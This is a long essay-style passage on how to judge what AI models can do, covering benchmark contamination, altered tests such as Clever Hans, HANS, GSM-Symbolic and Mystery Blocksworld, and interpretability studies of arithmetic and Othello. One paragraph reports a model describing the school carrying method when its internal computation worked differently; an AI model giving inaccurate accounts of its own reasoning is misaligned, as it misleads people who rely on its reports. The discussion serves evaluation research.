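Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, two of which are public. OpenAI introduced the model GPT-6 Astra in September and reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 in *GPT-6 Astra*. Vellum, a software company that reproduced OpenAI's table, gives the unrounded score as 97.6%, which is 40 of the 41 private problems.

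OpenAI's access cannot explain much of that. Epoch had held back 20 Tier 4 problems, and the June update removed seven problems in all. At least 13 of the 20 should therefore remain, and a model that missed only one problem must have solved at least 12 of them. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, which had no such access, scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41. These results are good evidence that machines can solve very hard mathematical problems with checkable answers, whatever OpenAI did with its copy. They are weaker evidence about problems nobody has solved yet, which a later section covers.

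### What a contaminated score leaves open

A leak removes a piece of evidence that the model can do the task. It does not show that the model cannot, though critics who discover a leak often draw that conclusion. In the first section's example, a correct answer to a leaked question left the sceptic's odds almost exactly where they had been, so it gave the sceptic no reason to become more doubtful.

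Some models exposed to leaked test questions still have the ability the test measures. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, showed clear signs of exposure in the GSM1k study. Its score fell by 6 points on the new problems, so exposure had made it look better at school arithmetic than it was. It still solved more than half of them, which shows that it could do school arithmetic. The answers were whole numbers that the model had to produce itself, so guessing would have solved almost none of the problems.

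It also helps to read what the model wrote before giving its answer, where that is available. GPT-5.2's remark about Django 4.1 showed that it was drawing on memory, which could not be seen from the score alone. A transcript can also show a model working out a solution. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested how much information such transcripts hold, using only questions that every leading model of the previous half-year had answered correctly. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. Its error was about a fifth that of a baseline using only the scores, although the method badly underrated the first models trained to reason at length.

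To show that a model lacks an ability, a critic needs a test that the model fails even though it can handle the format, the length and everything else the test incidentally requires. One way to get such a test is to write 1,205 new problems. Changing a well-known question so that the memorized answer is wrong takes much less work.

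## Experiments that alter the test

In 1904 people came to a courtyard in Berlin to watch a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. Hans seemed to read, spell, add and know the calendar. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, said he had taught the horse to think. The psychologist Carl Stumpf and other investigators watched closely and found none of the usual tricks. Then a younger researcher, Oskar Pfungst, changed the test by varying whether the questioner knew the answer.

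*Clever Hans* describes a series in which Pfungst held up cards with numerals on them so that only the horse could see them. Hans tapped the correct number in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it, and in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when they repeated each sum with the answer known. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that a tired or sulky horse could not explain the failures.

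Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans. The horse was right in 89% of the trials in which he could still see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. Hans wore the blinders in both, so discomfort can't explain the difference. Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, then unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the jerk. Anyone who learned the signal could make him tap whatever number they liked.

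A horse that answers by watching the questioner's head, rather than by adding, needs the questioner to know the sum. In the usual performance the questioner did know it, so either method would succeed, and thousands of successes in front of crowds were almost no evidence that the horse could do arithmetic. Pfungst's trials are an early example of an altered test, which is a test changed so that memory, shortcuts and the real ability would produce different results.

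The alteration has to remove the shortcut completely. Von Osten had first supplied blinders that were too small, and Hans strained to see around them. In 39 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen past them, and he answered 72% of these correctly. Observers who counted such trials as "unseen" had concluded that he needed no visual signal. Similarly, Hans named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates while a groom who knew the answers happened to be nearby.

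### Three changes and what they predict

A language model may answer a test question correctly without having the ability being tested, because its training data may contain the question or the wording may contain cues. Suppose a test asks, "Sara has 12 marbles and gives away 5. How many are left?" One model remembers the answer to this question. Another subtracts all the other numbers from the largest, a shortcut that works on many school problems. A third can actually solve it. All three answer 7. Harding and Sharadin proposed rewording the question or changing a number. A tester can also add an irrelevant fact. The table shows what each model should do after each change.

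| Change | Memory | Shortcut | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same answer ("After handing over 5 of her 12 marbles, how many does Sara keep?") | 7 if it remembers the content, a guess if only the exact words | 7 | 7 |
| Same wording, new answer (she gives away 4) | 7, which is now wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Irrelevant fact added (2 of the marbles are blue) | 7 if it recognises the question | 5, which is wrong | 7 |

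No single change to a test detects both memorization and this shortcut. Changing a number detects only memorization, and adding an irrelevant fact detects only the shortcut. Rewording the question is the weakest of the three changes. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a model that reproduces text it has seen from one that has learned which ideas go together. Small changes of wording are usually enough to disrupt the first, but the second can still answer a paraphrased question without reasoning step by step. In Singh's experiment with secret answers, described in the last section, most of the benefit of a leak also remained after rewording.

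Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, applied two of these changes to school problems in 11 languages. They tested three smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. They picked problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts without writing any reasoning, because it may well have memorized those answers. Then they changed one number in each problem so that the answer changed, and counted how often the model still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts.

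In English, the old answer came back for 27% to 32% of the problems when the models had to answer at once, and for 16% to 25% when they could write out their reasoning first. These are upper limits on memory, since about a tenth of the edited problems turned out to have the same answer as before. When the researchers only paraphrased the problems, the models still solved 70% to 86% of them at once, and 99% or 100% with written reasoning. Memory therefore explains some of the instant answers but probably not most of them. (Giving up the old answer is not the same as finding the new one, however, and the figures for changed numbers measure only the former. Some of the failures on paraphrases may also be bad luck, because a model that solved a problem once in ten attempts might miss it next time even if nobody changed a word.)

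### BERT and the word "not"

Training rewards a neural network for right answers, however it reaches them. If a crude cue gives the right answer often enough, the network may learn the cue instead of the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and two studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, became standard examples of it.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which each question gives a claim, a reason and two possible premises, and the model has to choose the premise that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right premise is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run got 77% right, three points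 below people who had no training in the task. This surprised Niven and Kao, because the questions seemed to need knowledge of the world that nobody had given BERT.

They found that the premises themselves contained cues to the correct answer. When only one of the two premises contained the word "not", choosing it was right 61% of the time, and there were other cues of this kind. BERT could reach 71% accuracy when it saw only the two premises, without the claim or reason.

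Niven and Kao then negated each claim but kept the premises the same. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other premise becomes the right one. As with the paired Winograd sentences, a program that ignores the change gets exactly one of the two questions right. BERT averaged 50% on the original and negated questions together, and its best run reached 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension".

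One of their arguments for this is weak. They accounted for the last six points of BERT's 77% by adding up gains from its best runs on parts of the question, but on average BERT did worse with the reason and premises than with the premises alone. The altered test doesn't depend on that sum. BERT also doesn't seem to have been merely confused by negated claims. If it had been, it would probably have kept its score of about 70% on the originals and guessed on the rest, for a total near 60%.

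### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed a shortcut that models might use and built a test to detect it. The task was to say whether one sentence implies another. A model can do well by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. In a popular training set, 2,158 examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it. Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which break the rule. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

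BERT scored 84% on the standard test. On HANS, BERT and three other networks were nearly always right when the answer was "yes". When it was "no", they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would have given 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Scores this far below chance show that the networks were following some misleading rule, because a network that just found the sentences strange or difficult would be right about half the time.

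Like the models, people found HANS harder than the standard test. Paid online workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on the standard test in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the online workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", so they weren't using the models' shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues next expanded the training data by about 8%, adding 30,000 sentences like those in HANS but not taken from it. BERT then did very well. When they left some types of sentence out of the extra training, results on those types were mixed. BERT handled new sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably", but scored 0% on passive sentences for which the right answer was "yes", apparently because it had learned to answer "no" to passives. So the original failure showed what one trained network was doing, but was poor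 evidence that networks of that kind could not learn to use word order.

Researchers still use BERT to study shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained version scores 84.6% on the standard test and 9.5% on the HANS sentences that share all their words but have the answer "no". A method for finding and suppressing shortcuts raised the HANS score to 54%, with large differences between runs. Newer models behave differently. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues gave HANS and four similar tests to Llama and Mistral language models that had no special training for the task. Given only the question, the models did poorly on nearly all the tests, but even one worked example improved their scores a great deal. The researchers also trained two models of their own and found almost no text from HANS in the training data. Many of the failures without examples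 therefore came from an auxiliary demand, the need to infer what the tester wanted.

### GSM-Symbolic

School mathematics is a harder case than HANS, because nobody knows in advance which shortcut a model might be using. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics test discussed earlier, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models. Each variant required the same steps as the original problem, so a model that understood the original should have been able to solve every variant.

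Scores varied more than one might expect. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set of 100 variants than on its worst. Changing the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the variants, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into the training data. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, though, the drop from the originals to the variants was negligible.

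The researchers also added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell for every leading model tested, by up to 65%, even when the prompt contained examples with similar distractions. The researchers suggest that language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

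Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and disputed the part about numbers. All 50 variants of a problem share its difficulty, so they aren't 50 independent results. After the researchers allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had said they kept the ranges close. Larger numbers make arithmetic slips more likely even when the method is right. Allowing for their size removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the change was also not significant with any of four other styles of prompt.

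A drop of a few points could be real without being statistically significant, because 100 original problems are too few to detect it reliably. But the finding about larger numbers also weakens the argument from 21 of the 25 models. All 25 were tested on the same 100 originals, and if those happened to have easier numbers, nearly all would do better on them without having memorised anything.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant remarks, and larger numbers could hardly explain a fall of 65%. That fall is better evidence of a shortcut, probably something like "use every number in the question". Schoolchildren often do this too, because school problems seldom contain spare numbers, so it would help to know how people do on the same questions. Not all language models have this fault. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026)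 applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed among the tested models when given distracting information. The stronger models also coped with most changes of format and wording.

### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat the average person on tests of analogy, including letter puzzles. In a typical letter puzzle, *a b c* changes to *a b d*, and the solver must change *i j k* in the same way. Most people answer *i j l*. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) suspected that the models were relying on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet, so they printed a scrambled alphabet above each puzzle. If it begins *x y l k w b f*, for example, then *x y l* changes to *x y k*, and *k w b* should change to *k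 w f*. People still did well, but the GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

Webb and his colleagues replied that the scrambled version added a new task. To find the letter two places after *w* in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to keep track of positions in a list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. When Webb's team let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it could solve these puzzles too. Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this objection by checking whether the models could name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, and they mostly could. But finding the next letter is easier than counting several places along, so the check didn't rule out counting errors as the cause of the failures.

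Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think difficulty with counting could explain the gap. They point out that people also have to keep track of positions, but can do so easily by looking at the printed alphabet. The program GPT-4 wrote could only do the counting. The model still had to work out that the last letter moves forward and by how much, which answers the objection that it solved the puzzles by programming and not by analogy. The original drop therefore shows only that GPT-4 without aids could not reliably use analogies in an arbitrary alphabet, not that it could not use them at all. The drop is also a poor guide to the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which can write out the alphabet and count along it before they answer.

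### A transparent bag

Psychologists test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In one version, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn. Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. A child who says Sam believes there is chocolate in the bag is keeping track of what Sam thinks as well as what is true. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved most tasks of this kind, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without anyone designing it.

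Tomer Ullman responded within weeks by making small changes to the test. When he made the bag transparent plastic, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5's answer was still that Sam believed the bag held chocolate. The model made the same kind of mistake when he specified that Sam couldn't read. Ullman argued that people should start out sceptical that a model has a theory of mind, and should give striking failures more weight than a good average score.

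Kosinski made the test harder. The version he published in 2024 had 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story, three matched stories in which the character knew the truth, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass a task. Guessing between the two possible answers to each story would succeed less than half a percent of the time. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. A model that always said Sam believes the label would fail every task about labels, so this result is a good reply to the simplest version of Ullman's explanation, though GPT-4 might still fail other variations that Ullman could try.

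Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues (2024) also looked into why models failed with the transparent bag. They changed Ullman's stories a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. One could call this inference an auxiliary demand, since it concerns plastic bags rather than beliefs. But knowing that people believe what they see is arguably a large part of theory of mind, in which case the test had found a real gap. Researchers can't use the data to choose between these descriptions until someone specifies what theory of mind includes.

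Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so recent models may well have been trained on them. A tester who wants to know whether a current model understands what Sam believes has to write new stories.

### Mystery Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which a hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues gave language models hundreds of these problems, then disguised them by giving the actions and conditions unhelpful names. In this version, which they called Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block might become "attack". The rules are unchanged and the prompt states them in full, so swapping the words turns a plan for one version into a plan for the other. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which treats the names only as labels.

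GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and less than 5% of the disguised ones. The researchers took this as evidence that models were drawing on familiar text about blocks instead of planning. In September 2024 they tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, which solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The gap remained, but it no longer supported the same conclusion, because a model could not solve half of the disguised problems by guessing. A valid plan takes several steps, which must all be legal and lead to the goal.

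Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp (2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on a wider range of planning problems. GPT-5 solved about as many of the ordinary problems as LAMA. All three models did worse when the researchers disguised the names, though the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for older models.

Meaningful names seem to help the models, but they probably help people too. Remembering that "attack" is possible only when "harmony" holds takes more work than knowing that a hand must be empty to pick something up. The group's early study tested people on ordinary Blocksworld, so we can't tell from it how much of the models' drop in performance people would share.

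### Auxiliary demands and fair alterations

These disputes are all about whether an alteration removed a shortcut or added an obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf call ignoring the second possibility "auxiliary oversight". They also note a double standard. Psychologists accept that a student may fail an exam because of nerves or pass it by cheating, so neither result proves what the student knows. Researchers who test language models are careful about successes but tend to treat failures as proof that the ability is missing.

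In one of their examples, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compare two ways of testing whether a language model is sensitive to grammar. A tester can show the model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is the better sentence, or can check which one the model considers more probable. The models often did better when their probabilities were compared directly. The explicit question requires a model to judge sentences, which is a different skill from being sensitive to grammar.

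A limit on computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation many times before it produces a word. They gave it a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, in which somebody "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". They changed only the number of repetitions. After a few, the model ranked "jars" higher, and after more, it ranked "glow sticks" higher.

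One could excuse any failure by blaming an auxiliary demand. Popper's rule for added hypotheses, from the first section, helps distinguish real demands from excuses, because a real demand implies a prediction. If counting was the obstacle, a model that gets help with counting should succeed. Webb and his colleagues tested this prediction, and it held.

A fair alteration also needs to be as difficult as the original in every respect except the one under study. GSM-Symbolic did not quite meet this condition because its numbers were larger. It is easier to control difficulty when a program writes the questions. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, generated fresh problems of 44 kinds, such as sorting lists and filling in Sudoku grids, and used software to find every valid solution, so that a model wouldn't lose marks for a correct answer the testers hadn't thought of.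 They also adjusted the size of each problem so that the answer would fit within the model's output limit. (A dispute over Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which a later section covers, was partly about this.)

People and models should get the same instructions and aids. In a study by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Tools can matter just as much. In BeyondBench, removing tools lowered overall accuracy by about 17% for GPT-5 and by about 44% for GPT-5 nano,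 a much smaller model.

Finally, testers should also give the altered version to people. McCoy and colleagues did this and found that HANS was harder for everyone, but only the models made the lopsided errors that the shortcut would produce. Without a human baseline, a critic may only be measuring how much harder the alteration made the test.

### Survival and failure

Passing many different altered versions of a test is strong evidence for an ability. Suppose a model with the ability passes each altered version 90% of the time, while a model that relies on a shortcut passes a third of the time because the shortcut happens to still work. Passing one version then favours the ability by a factor of only 2.7, but passing five favours it by a factor of about 143, provided the alterations are different enough to count as independent. Fifty new sets of numbers don't count as fifty alterations,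 since a model that subtracts everything from the largest number would pass with all of them.

A partial drop in scores is much weaker evidence that a machine cannot do something. It shows that the system performs worse under some conditions, which matters a lot to someone deciding whether to rely on it. Ullman's advice to give failures extra weight makes sense for that purpose. But o1-preview, which scored 98% on ordinary planning problems, still scored 53% on disguised ones. That 53% counts against the claim that machines cannot plan at all, because any explanation of the drop must also account for the plans that worked.

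A complete collapse in performance can be evidence that the ability is absent, if the alteration took away nothing that a competent subject would need. Pfungst's test of Hans met that condition, because Hans could see the cards as well as ever and answered the same questions correctly a moment later when the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst could also say exactly what Hans was doing instead of arithmetic. BERT's score of 0% on swapped subjects and objects is nearly as convincing, but it applies only to BERT as the researchers first trained it, because the same network learned to handle such sentences after more training.

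## Evidence from inside the model

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described the imaginary machine mentioned in the first section, which looks up every answer in a stored table. He argued that it would pass any test of conversation, however cleverly someone altered the test, and still have no intelligence. If he was right, behaviour alone can't settle whether a machine is intelligent, and researchers have to find out how it produces its answers. They can do some of this with neural networks, because they can read and change every number inside a network while it runs.

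### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After each new sentence from the questioner, it picks from the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far and prints the next sentence. The machine can reply sensibly to everything, but it has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

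Block compared the machine to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant only to people who don't know his method. Block thought that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, rather than merely echoing its makers. He also did not require a machine to think as people do. He wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but processed information differently. His argument excludes machines that recite stored replies, but leaves open what other processing would count as intelligent.

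Not everyone accepts that a machine's internal processing matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) attribute to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever the view that behaviour lets us reliably recognise acts such as answering a question. On this view, anyone who grants that a language model answers questions should also grant it the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. This may be a reasonable starting point, but people who watched Jones also had good reason to think him a genius until they learned what he was doing.

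A more practical objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. He considered an estimate of 10^1500 conversations for an hour's test, far more than the number of particles in the universe, and answered that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. That is a fair answer to someone who *defines* intelligence as good conversation, but in a dispute about an actual machine, the rival explanation must also be physically possible. The UNIFORM example implied about 10^94 possible strings of just 20 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so no physical system could store them all.

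Most of those strings are gibberish, which a table could leave out, so arithmetic gives a cleaner example. There are about 7 × 10^29 ways to choose three ten-digit numbers. A model with four billion weights can't store more than a tiny fraction of their sums, so if it adds randomly chosen sets correctly most of the time, it isn't looking up the answers. This reasoning doesn't work for a small range of numbers. Only about 500,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less, and a large model might have room for all of them.

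A machine that succeeds on a huge range of inputs may still be following shallow rules, because a rule can work on inputs that nobody has stored. Block suggested combining a smaller table with a "bag of tricks" like those of the chatbot ELIZA. Similarly, Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literal lookup tables, since they produce text that isn't in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise, but that a more careful sceptic can still say they succeed only on cases similar enough to their training examples.

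### Reading and editing a network

Millière and Buckner require two kinds of evidence to show that a network represents something, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. First, the network's internal activity must carry the information. Researchers check this with a probe, a small separate program trained to read the information from the activity. Second, the network must use the information. Researchers check this by changing the activity and seeing whether the output changes to match.

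A probe without the second check can mislead. Millière and Buckner describe how Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to tell whether a language model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that usually goes with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence.

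### A network that learned modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this addition, the count starts again from 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 is 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

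Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights. It turns each number into an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and combines two angles to get the angle of their sum. It does this on five clocks at once, which run at different speeds. If the clocks count equally, the score for each possible answer c to the sum a + b is

score(c) = the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113) over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

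Every cosine is 1 for the right answer, so 37 scores 5 as the answer to 100 + 50. The wrong answer 38 scores 0.71 on the first clock alone, close to the right answer's 1. Its total across all five clocks is about −2, so the two answers are clearly separated in the network's scores.

When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it improved slightly. So the network was using this method, and the activity that didn't fit the method was mostly noise.

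They could also follow how the method developed. The network memorised its training pairs during the first 1,400 passes, then built the general method between passes 1,400 and 9,400. Its results on unseen pairs stayed poor until training removed the memorised answers after pass 9,400, when they improved suddenly. Training removed those answers because it penalised large weights, and the general method needed less weight than they did. Without this or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised. Someone who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised, although it already contained a general method. Millière and Rathkopf use this case to show how one process in a network can hide a competence that another provides.

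This is about as complete as such evidence gets, and it refutes the claim that neural networks can only store examples. But the main network had a single layer and performed one simple task, and the researchers still needed a lot of manual work to understand it.

### Othello-GPT's board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the colour of each disc. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million random games. They gave it no rules and never showed it a board. In new games, the move it ranked first was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

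To check whether Othello-GPT was recalling games, the researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible first moves. That copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. They then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, while the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network.

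Next, they edited the board inside the network by adjusting its activity until the probe showed a change to one square. They then let the network continue and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position. An edit with no effect would have given 2.68. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have taken the moves from a remembered game. On those boards, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59.

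As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the original probes were complicated enough that they might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activity, had been wrong at least 20% of the time. Later researchers found that simple probes work well if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and that editing the model's internal board in these terms also changes its moves. This largely answers the objection. The first team had looked for the wrong categories, because the legal moves depend on whose disc is whose, not on which colour each player has.

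A probe might also predict much of the board even if the network had not tracked any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026) tested this by comparing the probes' results with predictions based on which squares had been played, by whom and how recently. It found that the case for an internal board is strongest when the squares are coded as "mine" or "yours".

The network's method may still be messy. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that it uses many local rules, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board, then using it to predict legal moves. Both descriptions could be right if many small rules carry out each step. Millière and Buckner also note that nobody has found Othello-GPT playing out future moves, though doing so wouldn't have helped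 it predict the random games it was trained on. The experiments refute the claim that a network trained only on sequences of symbols can learn only which symbols tend to follow which. They are not evidence that Othello-GPT can plan, and they don't show how well language models represent the much less orderly world that people write about.

### How language models add

In March 2025 Anthropic described how its Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation is common in human writing, so the model could repeat it without having used the method. A model's account of how it reached an answer is therefore weak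 evidence of the process it used.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a larger patchwork of simple rules in four language models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced parts of a model's activity with activity from a different problem to see which parts affected the answer. About 200 neurons (individual units) in each of the later layers were enough for the smaller Llama to answer correctly. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. For instance, one responded to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and others responded when the first number was even. Each rule slightly raised the score of the answers that fitted it, and the right answer usually had the highest total.

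The researchers then switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. The numbers in this study went only up to 1,000, so a large model might have had room to store all the sums. Test scores alone therefore could not have provided the evidence against a stored table, which comes from inside the models. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

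*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found a tidier mechanism in three mid-sized language models. Numbers were laid out along a helix, a line that goes round like a clock hand as it advances. The models appeared to combine the helices of two numbers into the helix of their sum, much as the small network did with its clocks. Nikankin and colleagues regard earlier findings of similar wave-like patterns as only part of the mechanism. The two accounts may overlap more than they seem to, since a neuron that responds to every even number also follows a wave that repeats every two numbers.

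Longer sums pose another problem, because language models write the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry from the far right. In 347 + 255, the first digit is 6 only because 7 + 5 carries a 1, which makes the middle column carry too. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models look only one digit ahead. A model that does this finds 4 + 5 = 9 in the middle column and can't determine whether that column will carry.

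In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, adds three ten-digit numbers, using 10,000 such sums. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" for each digit and rounds it down to a whole number to get the carry. The potential is calculated by adding up each column to the digit's right, dividing the nearest column's total by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and summing the results. For the first digit of 347 + 255, the potential is 0.9 + 0.12, or 1.02, so the carry is 1. If the model's estimate is slightly too low, it will miss the carry and write 5 instead of 6. The errors were concentrated near such thresholds. Distant columns contribute very little to the potential, which might also explain why other researchers found that models used only the next column to predict a carry.

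Probes could often read the right digit from Qwen's activity even when the model wrote a wrong one. Wen and colleagues used probes to check whether the column total and the carry were consistent with the digit, and corrected many of the errors while the model was running. The wrong answers were therefore poor evidence that the model hadn't computed what it needed, though it didn't turn this into a correct answer without help.

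Another follow-up from 2026, Goodfire's *A geometric calculator*, found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses its mechanism for addition to answer calendar questions. To name the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. This reuse is hard to explain if the model just remembers which words go together. However, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic an open problem.

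### Is a patchwork of rules real arithmetic?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it is arithmetic. The school method works for numbers of any length because it depends on how numbers are built, whereas a patchwork of rules works only where the rules happen to add up to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues draw this contrast themselves. They found that the smaller Llama had relevant rules even for the problems it got wrong. Those problems had, on average, more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but the neurons supported the right answer slightly less. Someone who had mastered a reliable procedure would not make mistakes for that reason.

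Millière and Rathkopf warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to treat any difference from the human method as proof that a machine lacks real competence. They imagine a language model that has learned a general method for addition. They argue that it would be competent because its method works generally, even if that method looked nothing like human thought, whereas a model with a giant table of memorised sums would not be, because it couldn't handle new ones.

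This seems the better standard, and it agrees with Block's remarks about Martians. It also explains why the small network's clocks count as modular addition even though no child learns to add that way. But the patchwork's errors still count against it. A critic has reason to deny the ability if the patchwork misses carries from two columns away, but not merely because people don't add like that. By this standard, the language models in these studies could add over a limited range, with predictable weaknesses.

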